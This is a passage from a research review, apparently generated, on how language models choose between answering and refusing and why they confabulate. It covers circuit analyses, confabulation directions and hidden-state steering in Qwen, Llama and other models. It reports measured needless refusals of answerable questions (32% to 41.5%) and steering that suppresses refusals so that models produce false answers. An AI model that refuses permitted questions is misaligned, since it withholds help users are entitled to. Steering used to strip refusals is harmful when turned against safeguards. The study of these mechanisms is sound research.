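Refusal isn't the default in every model. Kazei searched 32,768 features of Qwen3-1.7B and found several linked to refusals but none that marked confabulations in general. The model refused only questions about events after its training data ended. Kazei concludes that it answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude, refusing 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly.

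Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and refusing. Just before the answer began, they took the score of the most likely token that would not begin a refusal and subtracted the score of the most likely token that would. A positive result means the model prefers to answer. This number separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The models therefore had information about which questions were unanswerable but often answered them anyway.

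Nguyen and colleagues traced this number to a small set of attention heads and feed-forward networks, typically about 5% of the total. Support for answering built up through the first 80% of the layers, and the parts that promoted refusal mostly acted after that. Strengthening those parts up to threefold lowered false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even strengthening them a thousandfold did not eliminate the false answers.

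Removing the parts labelled as promoting answers flipped 31.7% of the decisions from refusing to answering and 3.4% the other way. This complicates the idea that some parts promote answering while others oppose it, which predicts more refusals after the removal. The labels depend on whether a part contributes more to answering when a question is answerable, so these parts seem to help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

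The circuit and attractor accounts do give different explanations of why a model answers at all. Liang and colleagues attributed their model's invented codes to a missing attractor basin, but the model's training could also have weakened a refusal circuit. The circuit account doesn't explain where the digits of an invented code come from once the model answers, and an attractor could still produce them.

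### Directions linked to invented facts

Ardoin and colleagues looked for a direction in the hidden states without identifying the parts of the model that produce it. They asked Llama 3 8B about real and made-up things in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports and medical conditions. They took the layer 14 hidden states from just before the answer began, compressed them to keep only the main patterns of variation, and averaged them separately for real and made-up things. The direction was the difference between the two averages.

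The direction transferred well between some topics. A classifier trained on celebrities was right 95.8% of the time on the other categories, but one trained on medical questions was right only 51.2% of the time, close to chance. Training on questions that needed no knowledge, such as the last letter of Marie Curie's name, also gave results near chance. The direction therefore seems to reflect more than whether a name is familiar.

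Ardoin and colleagues then pushed the hidden state along the direction they had found for celebrities. When asked about the fictitious "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", the unmodified model listed headaches and numbness among its early signs. The model answered that no such disorder exists when pushed away from confabulation, and described a gradual loss of movement and mental abilities when pushed towards it. Both descriptions were false but differed in content, so the direction more clearly affects whether the model invents an answer than what it invents.

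Moderate pushes reduced confabulation but left most answers about real things intact. Stronger ones made the model deny knowing real things too, or write incoherent text. Akarlar reported nearly the reverse, that false answers were hard to leave and true ones easy to disrupt. However, Ardoin and colleagues counted a refusal as an escape from confabulation, while Akarlar looked for the right answer.

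Kazei measured how far such a push goes. The test used 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly. The push came once, before the first word of the answer:

| Push towards refusal, relative to the length of the hidden state | Answers that open like a refusal | Answers that are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

After the push, most answers opened with words that usually begin this model's refusals, such as "As of", but still went on to say something false. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing the hidden state, also produced refusals about a third of the time. The push therefore seems to work mainly by changing the first word. If refusals had a deep basin of their own, those opening words should have led to a refusal more often.

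The opening word can't fully determine whether the model refuses, though. In Nguyen and colleagues' models, the preference at the first token matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. But imposing an opening on a model is a poor way to cause the behavior that usually follows it, so something else in the hidden states probably supports the refusal in ordinary runs.

Pushing the hidden state away from refusal had a stronger effect. A push 1.2 times as long as the hidden state turned 77% of refusals into false answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. Removing a refusal therefore mostly produced a guess, with little sign that the model had stored the correct answer.

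The effect also doesn't depend much on the exact direction. Kazei found three candidate directions using a classifier, a sparse autoencoder, and a search for the push that best produced refusal words. They were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but all had similar effects on the answers.

A steering direction can exist alongside attractors, since pushing the hidden state along it might move the state from one basin into another. Neither steering experiment measured whether smaller pushes fade over the following layers, as they would with an attractor.

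### Where the predictions differ

The statistical predictions below concern arbitrary facts, and the attractor predictions depend partly on which version of that account is true.

| Question | Attractors | Statistics | Circuits | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does a small push to the hidden state do? | It fades unless it crosses a boundary | No prediction | It changes the choice only if the model was nearly undecided | It shifts the odds of refusing, more so if larger |
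| What does rewarding refusal do? | It helps only if training reshapes the basins | It reduces guessing | It strengthens refusal without adding facts | It moves more states to the refusal side |
| Does the false content come from similar stored facts? | Yes, if it is a blend | Not necessarily, since any plausible answer will do | No prediction | No prediction |
| What changes in a larger model? | Possibly more stored facts, but also more confident errors | Facts missing from the training text stay missing | Recognition may improve, but partial recognition can still mislead | The direction may become clearer |

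Kazei's pushes don't settle the first question. Half of the answers opened like refusals after a push of 0.3. This fits a gradual effect, but it also fits a sharp boundary for each question, if the push was large enough to cross half of them. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look for a boundary in one question at a time.

The reward experiments favour the statistical account on the second question, but an attractor theorist can reply that the training changed the basins. A better test would be to train a model to refuse and then suppress the refusal. If the model gave the same false answers as before the training, the training would have changed whether it answers but not what produces the answers. Kazei's reverse push produced false answers by suppressing refusal, but it used an existing model, so nobody knows what that model would have answered before it learned to refuse.

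Rival explanations have a harder time accounting for where the false content comes from. Overshadowing offers one explanation without attractors, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises a similar one, in which an association that is common in the training text overrides the one the prompt supports. This predicts that false answers should depend on how often they appeared in training, whereas if the model blends stored memories, they should depend on how similar those memories are to the prompt. Researchers could test which is right by teaching a model made-up facts in which the entity most similar to the one being asked about has a rare answer and less similar entities share a common answer.

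Within each family that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the larger model usually separated answerable from unanswerable questions better, and Ardoin and colleagues found a clearer direction in Qwen2.5-14B than in the 7B version. But training may matter more than size. On PopQA benchmark questions, Kazei measured how much the hidden state improved predictions of whether an answer would be right, compared with the wording of the question alone. The gain was 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, but 24.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen3-4B. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't mention similar training.
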